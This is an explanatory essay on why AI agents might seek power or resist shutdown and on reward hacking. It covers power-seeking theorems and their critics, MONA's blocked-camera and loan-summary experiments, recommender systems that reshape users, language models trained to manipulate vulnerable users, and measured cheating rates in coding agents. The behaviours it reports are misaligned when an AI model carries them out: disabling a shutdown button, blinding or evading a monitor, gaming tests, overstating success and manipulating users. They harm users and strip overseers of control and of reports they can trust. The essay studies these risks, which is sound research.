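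When rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, an agent at the junction with γ = 0 chooses each of its three options a third of the time, because it looks only at the next state. An agent that maximises average reward goes right 47 per cent of the time, goes left 29 per cent of the time and shuts down 24 per cent of the time.

The result about shutdown does not hold for every γ. Suppose the reward is 1 in seven of the eight states and 0 in the other. Shutting down beats turning left if the zero is at the left-hand entrance or the lower cell, since an agent that turns left can't avoid either. Turning left beats shutting down only if the zero is at the terminal state. So at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, two arrangements favour shutdown over left and one favours left over shutdown. Under average reward, one arrangement favours each, because the agent passes through the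 entrance only once. Thorstad overlooks the entrance when summarising the theorems as ranking left above shutdown at any discount rate.

Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment, as it does for Blackwell optimality. Turner and colleagues leave open whether the corresponding claim holds for the chance that an action is optimal.

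An action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most goals. In another example from the same paper, one action leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. This is possible because power measures how much reward an agent could get on average, not how often an action is optimal.

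### How the count depends on the state

All of these results count states, so they depend on what the designer or theorist treats as a separate state. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to shut down and then presses one of two buttons, twice. The presses select one of four outcomes if the agent is still running, but do nothing if it has shut down. Only one of the five possible outcomes follows shutdown, so if each outcome has an independent random reward, shutdown is best for 20 per cent of reward functions.

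If the state also records every button press and the reward depends on the whole record, staying on no longer has an advantage, even though the physical situation is the same. Four of the eight possible records follow shutdown, so shutdown is best for half of all reward functions. The same thing happens in any environment where every action leads to a new state and every state offers the same number of actions. The state graph is then a tree whose branches all have the same shape, so no branch has an advantage when rewards are random and independent.

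A log of a machine's actions after shutdown is arguably artificial, because a machine that has really shut down presses no buttons. But the present state of a realistic environment may still contain much of its history, as a room with a working security camera does. If the environment is deterministic and can be run backwards, its present state determines its whole past.

A better reply is that people do not choose reward functions at random from all possible ones. Twenty presses of a two-way button have about a million possible records, and a reward function that scored each one separately would be too long for anyone to write down. Designers mostly write rewards that ignore idle button presses. If a reward ignores what happens after shutdown, all the records that follow shutdown become one outcome and the original count returns. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces a claim about most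 reward functions with one about those people write.

Thorstad makes a related point by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If an agent can settle in any of three ordinary states or 97 Dreamland states, and all 100 have independent random rewards, then Dreamland is best for 97 per cent of reward functions. Taken at face value, the theorems would make the danger easy to remove. Thorstad agrees that a sensible agent would see no important difference between counting one sheep and counting another, but points out that rejecting the Dreamland result for this reason means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

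The example of the vase on the short path shows the same dependence. Turner and colleagues note that breaking a vase reduces the agent's options, so most reward functions favour leaving it intact. The robot's reward function was an exception because it covered only the prize, so the robot broke the vase. Designers often write reward functions like this.

### From the theorems to real agents

The theorems describe optimal policies in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues say plainly that they do not prove that a superintelligent system will seek power. An argument from the theorems to a danger for humanity needs at least four further premises:

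1. The agent plans well enough, and far enough ahead, to behave much like an optimal policy.
2. What most reward functions favour is a good guide to what this agent's goals will favour.
3. Keeping its options open will lead the agent to resist shutdown and take control of resources at people's expense.
4. It will do so to an extent that permanently disempowers humanity.

The results assume that the agent plans optimally, but a real agent can use only the options it knows how to reach. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five terminal states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows how to reach only the other three states has power ¾, the average of the best of three draws, instead of ⅚, the average of the best of five. Turner's 2022 dissertation,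 *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended the results to a wide range of decision procedures that people can redirect towards different goals by changing their parameters. The argument therefore depends less on optimality, but whether training produces such agents is an empirical question.

Thorstad concentrates his criticism on the use of randomly chosen goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more ways of assigning values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit it. Similarly, the number of assignments that favour avoiding shutdown does not show how likely training is to produce one. An earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking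 theorems do not show* (2024), objects that the theorems leave out the designers' judgement altogether. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to write good reward functions, but say it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

Reward errors are common, as the earlier sections show. Designers omit a variable, choose a proxy or get a weight wrong, but most of the intended reward remains. Because these errors do not resemble random rearrangements of the reward, the theorems give little guidance on how often they favour control. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports the worry more directly, because its agent takes resources from whatever its reward omits and the model does not assume that the agent's goals are random.

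Thorstad also doubts that errors will be large enough in capable systems. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Turner's dissertation answers this kind of reassurance by distinguishing knowledge from motivation. An agent may correctly predict that people would disapprove of a plan and still carry it out if its objective gives their disapproval no weight. Thorstad accepts the distinction but thinks his opponents must argue that agents would be this indifferent instead of assuming it. His evidence is thin, because a model that recognises a bad plan in a hypothetical question may still carry one out after training has rewarded it.

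In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would have better than even odds of being rational for her. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such.

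Gallow differs from Turner and colleagues partly because he accounts for the time, effort and risk involved in acquiring something useful. He distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources delays the delivery. As with the ten-step trip, extra capacity is worth having only if the agent can use it for long enough to make up for the time and effort spent getting it.

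An agent also doesn't necessarily have to take choices away from people to have more of its own. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies will gather resources to the detriment of other agents, but they acknowledge having no formal account of when this happens.

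An agent may want more control without wanting enough to disempower anyone. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Few people pursue great power at serious cost to others, and fewer still want to rule the world. The argument succeeds only if an agent values power more than everything a takeover would destroy, and none of the theorems measures that trade-off.

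### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney (2025) is more favourable to the basic idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, written partly in reply to Gallow and Thorstad. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximise the expected utility of the final outcome, with no penalty for delay, rather than discounted reward. He assumes only that their utilities favour no outcome in advance, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out and that no agent is indifferent to everything.

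Tarsney measures an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from it. If one position allows everything that another allows and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the possibilities in every direction, as a general-purpose resource might, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and would also accept some small risk of a worse outcome to reach it. This account also covers survival, assuming that a living agent could always produce the effects of its own death by doing nothing.

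In practice, one position's options seldom include all of another's, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

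| Agent | Utility from ruling one outcome out | Utility from making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Finds one outcome worthless and the rest perfect | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Finds one outcome perfect and the rest worthless | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that gets high reward from most outcomes benefits more from avoiding the worst ones, while an agent that gets high reward from only a few benefits more from a better chance of reaching the best ones. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we cannot say which position is more powerful in a way that predicts behaviour.

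The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal has reason to seek that position over one with little influence, unless it already expects a good outcome or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence would let us predict a good deal about agents with such an opportunity, and much less about agents in a world where many parties limit each other's power.

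An agent can have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has complete power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney does not defend the claim that real systems will have anything like random goals, but he adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is ample reason to worry.

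### Patience and the shutdown button

Besides counting goals, another way to connect long horizons with control is to fix a single goal and ask how much reward an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and its operators will press a shutdown button after the current step. Disabling the button would preserve later rewards worth γ + γ² + … = γ / (1 − γ).

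| γ | Most the agent would pay to disable the button |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 999 |

A penalty of 50 for touching the button would deter this agent only when γ is below about 0.98, so it would work at 0.9 but not at 0.99. If the agent instead lost 1 at every step, it would accept the same penalties to get the button pressed, much as a large step penalty makes an agent jump into a pit.

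Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this trade-off in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). If an agent's preferences meet a few conditions, then the more patient it is, the more it will give up to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Lowering γ is therefore a partial safeguard, but it also makes the agent less useful, because an impatient agent neglects long projects that its owner cares about. Thornley presents the result as a guide to which of the conditions a designer might give up.

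Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue in a 2024 *Science* paper that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises reward over a long period would have reason to secure that reward by preventing people from interfering with it. Testing would not settle whether a particular agent is safe, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, and a test that offers a real opportunity to escape control is itself dangerous. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and closely control the resources needed to build them.

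Their argument starts from one objective, the agent's own reward, so Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged goals does not affect it. The argument does depend on whether a trained agent pursues reward at all. The proposal also needs a measure of how far ahead an agent plans. γ alone does not provide one, because it discounts per step and the length of a step varies between agents.

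## Strategies that pay off only over several steps

Disabling a shutdown button earns an agent no immediate reward, but the agent benefits from the rewards that come later. Some reward hacks depend on the same kind of preparation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two forms of reward hacking. Single-step reward hacking is one undesired action that earns a high reward, such as a flattering answer that a chatbot's user marks as helpful. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that earns a high return over several steps, where at least two of the steps are necessary and neither is enough alone.

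One test environment is a small grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera, pushing the other into the hole undetected, and then pushing in the first. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, but it keeps the episode from ending after one box, so the agent can earn the reward for the second.

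### How credit reaches the first step

Suppose the honest route takes 4 steps and the hack takes 14, where the first box goes in at step 8 and the second at step 14. Without discounting, the honest route returns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and the hack returns 2 − 0.14 = 1.86.

An agent with a model of the grid can find the better route by value iteration, which calculates values backwards from a horizon:

V(s) ← max [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ]

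Here the maximum is taken over the available actions a, and s′ is the next state. All values start at zero, and each round of updates carries reward back by one step. After three rounds, no reward from a box has reached the starting position, so the agent has no reason to push anything. After 4 to 13 rounds, the honest route looks best. After 14 rounds, the reward for the second box has also reached the start, so the agent begins by blocking the camera.

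Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, can learn multi-step strategies without a model of the environment. They strengthen each action according to the rewards that followed it. If the agent happens to block the camera and then scores twice, training strengthens the push that blocked the camera along with the pushes that scored, even if nobody understands why blocking the camera helped.

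Discounting weakens this connection but does not remove it. In this example, the honest route is best when γ is below about 0.91, and the hack is best above that.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, breaks the connection. An ordinary learner maximises the return, but a MONA agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises

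rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an evaluator's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent is trained as if γ were 0, so it learns a long plan only if each step earns enough reward or approval at the time.

Unlike potential-based rewards, approval does not cancel out over an episode, so the evaluator's forecasts help to decide which long-term strategy the agent learns.

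A short-sighted learner can perform well if the approval it receives is a good forecast of future reward. If the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected future reward when a particular expert takes over, MONA does at least as well as that expert from every state, because it chooses the best next action given what the expert would achieve afterwards. In both cases, performance means performance on the written reward.

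Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show what each kind of learner has reason to control. The diagram is a graph whose arrows run from each quantity to those it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that quantity, to something the agent's training maximises. For an ordinary learner at step i, such chains have the form

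aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ,

where a is the action, s the state, r the reward and j any later step. The learner therefore has a control incentive over every later state and reward. A MONA agent's training at step i maximises only that step's immediate reward and approval. Their theorem states that the agent has a control incentive over those two quantities and the current state, and over nothing later. When it pushes a box, it has no incentive to control what the camera will see ten steps from now.

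The agent still has an incentive to make a useless step look promising to the evaluator. The theorem also doesn't rule out a hack that begins by accident. If a preparatory step earns approval for some other reason, the agent may take it and later exploit the result.

### Writing tests and judging loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning by training a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. Both learners received the same rewards at the same steps, differing only in whether the reward for the second step also affected training on the first.

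In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained each method ten times. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it much.

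The ordinary learner earned more of the written reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on high-quality tests it had not seen. After about 500 training steps, it often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it tended to write tests that all had the same answer, and code that always returned that answer.

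Suppose the scorer gives thorough tests 0.10 and trivial ones 0.08. If the code then passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, adding the fraction passed gives totals of 0.70 and 1.08. The ordinary learner gains 0.38 by writing trivial tests. The MONA agent loses 0.02 on the first step by doing so, and the later gain does not affect its choice.

This explanation works only if the scorer gives thorough tests at least slightly higher scores than trivial ones. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests, which are also correct. Lindner thought the scorer probably gave thorough tests higher scores despite its instructions. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. In that version, MONA would reward both kinds of test equally, and the result would depend on the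 model's existing tendencies.

In the second task, the model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

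In five training runs per method, MONA scored about 0.4 and the ordinary learner scored higher. The monitor gave both almost no penalties. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary learner's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same. The ordinary learner had therefore used nationality without the monitor detecting it.

The monitor's penalty may not have caused this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary learner still used nationality without mentioning it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can miss a hack, but it is weaker evidence that penalties teach a model to hide one.

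Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the hack needed both steps by giving the ordinary learner's summaries to a copy of the model that they did not train further. Early in training, the copy's decisions scored nearly as well as the learner's, so the hack needed little coordination between the steps. Later, the learner's decisions scored considerably better than the copy's, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other.

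These tasks show that a multi-step hack can arise in a language model and that MONA can prevent it, but the researchers designed both tasks to make a hack possible. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a practical coding agent this way, and that he most wanted to see tests in realistic settings. Another experiment, in which two agents bid in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary learners to collude and MONA agents to compete, but the ordinary learners tried colluding and then settled on competing too.

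### How far ahead the agent optimises

The blocked-camera task allows the horizon to vary. An agent can optimise the rewards over M steps plus an approval for the state it reaches. At M = 1 this is MONA, and when M covers the whole episode it is ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike a lower γ, this limit gives no weight to rewards beyond the horizon.

The researchers used value iteration on a four-by-four grid. They first computed a policy that pushes in one box as intended, then used its values as the approval. With accurate approval, the fully short-sighted agent did the task properly, and agents blocked the camera more often as their horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but some horizons still gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the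 task, but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could optimise without learning to cheat. But a designer who has not discovered the hack cannot know how many steps it takes, so they cannot use this result to choose a safe horizon.

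MONA can also undo a hack that an agent has already learned. In one experiment, a neural network started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA replaced it with the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as learning from scratch took. This suggests that MONA does not work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

The approval in these experiments came from a reward function that correctly penalised the second box. A designer who had that function could train the agent on it directly. The results therefore show how MONA behaves with a good evaluator, but not how to obtain one.

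An agent with a shorter horizon can sometimes earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, the maximum possible, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The best action can switch back and forth as the horizon grows or as γ rises.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An evaluator might try to improve a forecast by finding out what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They let a fixed copy of the model make a decision based on each summary, and used the resulting reward as the approval for that summary. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality.

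The agent was still optimising only one step, but the approval now included the reward from the second step, so the summary again received credit for the final decision. The table lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe in the researchers' judgement.

| Source of approval | Multi-step hacks it can still reward |
|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Those the evaluator's own plan would include |
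| The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Those whose first steps look useful to the evaluator |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, predicts the result | Those the forecaster foresees but the evaluator does not recognise as hacks |
| The evaluator finishes the task in a simulator | Those the agent can steer the evaluator into completing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Those that work in the simulator |
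| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | All those that ordinary training can reward |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out. The methods lower in the table can approve better plans but are also more likely to reward a plan for its result when nobody understands how it works.

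### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the evaluator.

That argument depends on the length of a step. Lindner suggests making steps as long as possible without giving the model time to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not recover from. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Safe steps may have to be shorter for more capable agents.

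Agents trained with MONA also miss good strategies that the evaluator doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. Filan is less sure, because expert players took the move seriously once they saw it, even though few would have played it. Some other computer openings look bad until a player explores the next ten moves or so. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to measure how far it could surpass its evaluator.

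In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward. They thought MONA would be worth the loss in performance only once developers could no longer do this.

### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training may not prevent long-term manipulation. Filan explains the objection using the example of an agent that writes a book one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the evaluator has to imagine how the book will continue. If the imagined book contains propaganda that the evaluator finds persuasive, or does not recognise as propaganda, they may approve of the first paragraph and so reward the agent for starting a manipulative plan.

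The objection also has a mathematical form. Any approval function M(s, a) can be turned into an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best action in the next state has an approval of 4, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. A long-horizon learner trained on this reward values the action at 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5, which equals its approval. It therefore has the same best policy as a short-sighted learner that maximises approval. If that policy requires long-term planning, short-sighted training can favour planning as much as long-horizon training does.

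On this view, myopic training makes the evaluator's job harder for little benefit, because judging each move in Go takes far more knowledge than recognising a win.

Supporters can reply that the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot change how its reward is computed. A long-horizon learner has a reason to seek out an action that would raise every later reward, while a short-sighted learner benefits only if the action raises its reward or approval immediately.

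They can also reply that mistakes in approval are usually less dangerous than mistakes in a reward function. The boat-racing game's score rewarded endless circling without anyone having to approve of it. A person judging each turn would have had to approve of the circling again and again. But this advantage can disappear if the evaluator waits for the result before judging the steps. The evaluator may then approve of every action that led to an impressive outcome, including the ones that set up a hack.

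In response to Ngo's objection, Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could score best under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to reach it because the preparatory steps usually look strange and earn less approval than ordinary ones. Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic story about an agent that makes chemicals and, by chance, makes one that would leave the evaluator slightly intoxicated. The evaluator foresees that they would feel good and approve, so they approve now, and each stronger version earns more approval. Lindner did not object to the logic, but doubted that such cases were likely.

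The danger is greatest when an evaluator can foresee a plan's good result but not the bad means of reaching it. An evaluator who foresees neither has no special reason to approve the plan, and one who foresees both can reject it. In Filan's more realistic example, an agent sets up a company or another program to pursue a goal, and the evaluator may correctly predict that it will succeed but not how. Farquhar and colleagues' results with outcome-based approval suggest that this gap in foresight matters, though they did not test human evaluators.

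An agent may also plan ahead without being rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained to predict one word at a time can still write coherent paragraphs, and that a model may have learned a character that pursues hacks of its own accord. Carlsmith, in a report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training, argues that training for long-term goals makes a model more likely to have goals that extend beyond the training episode. He thinks this also applies to short episodes if their purpose is to induce long-term optimisation. MONA's far-sighted approval could make such goals more likely.

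### Changing the people who give feedback

A user's preferences are part of the environment, and a system that chooses what the user sees can change them. Suppose a news service shows a reader one article a day and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The reader clicks on ordinary articles 50 per cent of the time. They click on provocative ones 30 per cent of the time for the first ten days, then 70 per cent of the time once they have come to like them. At γ = 0.9, the expected return is 5.0 from showing only ordinary articles and 4.4 from showing only provocative ones. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 50 and 66. Provocative articles give the higher return when γ is above about 0.933, the value at which a reward ten days away counts half as much as an immediate one.

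*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) models media recommendation as a Markov decision process and uses a causal influence diagram to show how a system could benefit from changing its users, which the paper calls user tampering. In a simulation, standard Q-learning learned to make recommendations that shifted the users' preferences. An ordinary algorithm can therefore find this strategy when simulated users respond in ways that make it rewarding, but the study did not measure what any deployed recommender does to people.

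In the news example, a service with γ = 0 would have no incentive to change its reader. But Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that setting γ to 0 does not always produce short-sighted behaviour. They call an incentive hidden if a learner acts as though it did not exist, and study how changes to the training method can reveal such incentives.

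One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more now but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore defect, although it would earn more in the long run by cooperating.

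A simple policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 nearly always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Learners that cooperated gave themselves better conditions later, so they scored well and the selection process copied them. Each learner's reward function and discount factor had not changed.

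Q-learning with γ = 0 could also fail without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, it mostly compares the reward for cooperating after cooperating (0) with the reward for defecting after defecting (−½). It cannot detect that its previous action caused the difference, so this is a case of aliasing.

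These results matter for MONA too. If developers train several short-sighted agents and keep the one that performs best over the long term, that choice could favour the multi-step strategies that the training was meant to prevent.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's preparation benefited another. The rotation worked well in the simple tests, though learners in some small populations still cooperated up to a fifth of the time. It did not work in a simulated news service, where reading about a topic always increased a user's interest in it and dissatisfied users visited less often.

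In that simulation, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, so tests on weaker systems would have missed it. The simulation included effects on users by design, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify such effects, not that real news services have them.

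A designer can try to estimate a system's effect on users and penalise that effect, instead of hiding the incentive. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a way to predict how a recommender would change preferences before deployment. They defined which changes counted as safe and penalised departures from them. In simulations, recommenders with the penalty stayed much closer to the safe changes than those without it. The researchers hope to apply the method to real user data, but it needs a model of how people's choices reveal their preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

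Deciding which changes to a user's preferences are safe raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for side effects. One measure uses the user's initial preferences, but a recommender that preserves those could discourage changes the user would welcome. People also change their minds because of good arguments, which a designer may not want to prevent. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them the same.

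Language models can learn to influence people in conversation as well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned extreme manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

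That makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them. The experiment did not involve a deployed system, so it cannot show how often real users meet such behaviour. MONA would not necessarily prevent the behaviour, because a manipulative reply that earns an immediate thumbs-up is a single-step hack.

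## Long tasks and reward hacking in language-model agents

Language models learned to manipulate simulated users who rated one conversation at a time. Developers now also let language models work alone for hours on a program or a research problem, running commands, editing files and reading the results. A longer task gives an agent more to remember and more ways to fail. Agents often cheat on such tasks, but it is less clear whether the length causes the cheating.

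### A whole task as one episode

We can describe this work as reinforcement learning by counting each command the model issues as an action. The environment's state includes the files, the running programs and the software that tests the result. The agent state is the context window plus any saved notes the model reads back. An episode is one whole task, and the reward is often a single score at the end, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

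Some published training experiments fit this description. Ward and colleagues, for example, scored Qwen3-8B only at the end of each attempt. Farquhar and colleagues, however, rewarded both steps of their tasks. Commercial developers publish less. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods but gives neither its reward function nor its discount factor, so we can only infer that the description fits systems like this one.

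An agent may learn little from a single score at the end of a long task unless discounting is slight. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it receives the score, and each token counts as a step. At γ = 0.99, the score has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at the first token. To keep half its weight there, γ would have to be about 0.99993. If the developer treats the whole attempt as one action, γ has no effect.

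With no discounting and a pass-or-fail score, a strategy's return is its probability of passing. Finishing early earns nothing extra, so a shortcut has a higher return than honest work only if it is more likely to pass. When every step of an honest solution has to go right, longer solutions are less likely to pass. If each step goes right 98 per cent of the time, a 10-step solution passes 82 per cent of the time and a 50-step solution only 36 per cent. A shortcut that passes 70 per cent of the time, whatever the length, is therefore worse than honest work on the 10-step task and better on the 50-step task. On an impossible task, any shortcut with some chance of passing has a higher return than honest work.

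The shortcut itself may take only a step or two, even in a very long task, so MONA would not necessarily prevent it.

### What an agent carries forward

When the text of a task no longer fits in the context window, the software around the model has to drop or summarise the older parts. A summary acts as a state abstraction, because it treats all the histories that would produce it as the same state. If the summary leaves out an instruction to keep the results private, the agent can no longer distinguish the task from one where it may publish them.

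OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training a model to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures. An agent can break a rule because it has lost track of the rule, so the task reward was not necessarily wrong in these cases.

Saved records can also spread cheating between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

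Some of the experiments changed only whether the cheat was labelled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and most copied it when it was labelled as rejected. Copying an accepted cheat could be a reasonable guess about how to score well, because the label indicates that the checker will let it through. This is a weaker explanation for copying a rejected cheat.

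The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, these experiments show that information in the agent state can cause cheating. They do not test the effect of task length.

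### Asking agents not to cheat

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, published early measurements in June 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results for one task with different instructions.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
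| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All these rates are multiples of 5, so each instruction may have been tested in as few as 20 runs. In that case, 80 and 70 per cent would differ by only two runs. The table is better evidence that these instructions failed to stop the cheating than that one wording works better than another.

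METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covers tests from February and March. According to Rogero, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. This figure includes failed attempts to cheat and applies only to those tasks.

Rogero also cites the research organisation Transluce, which analysed programming sessions with real users. Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found a severe case in nearly 2 per cent of the sessions. Agents therefore also cheat in ordinary use, but this rate cannot be compared with METR's because Transluce counted different behaviour in different tasks.

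### Chains of dependent steps

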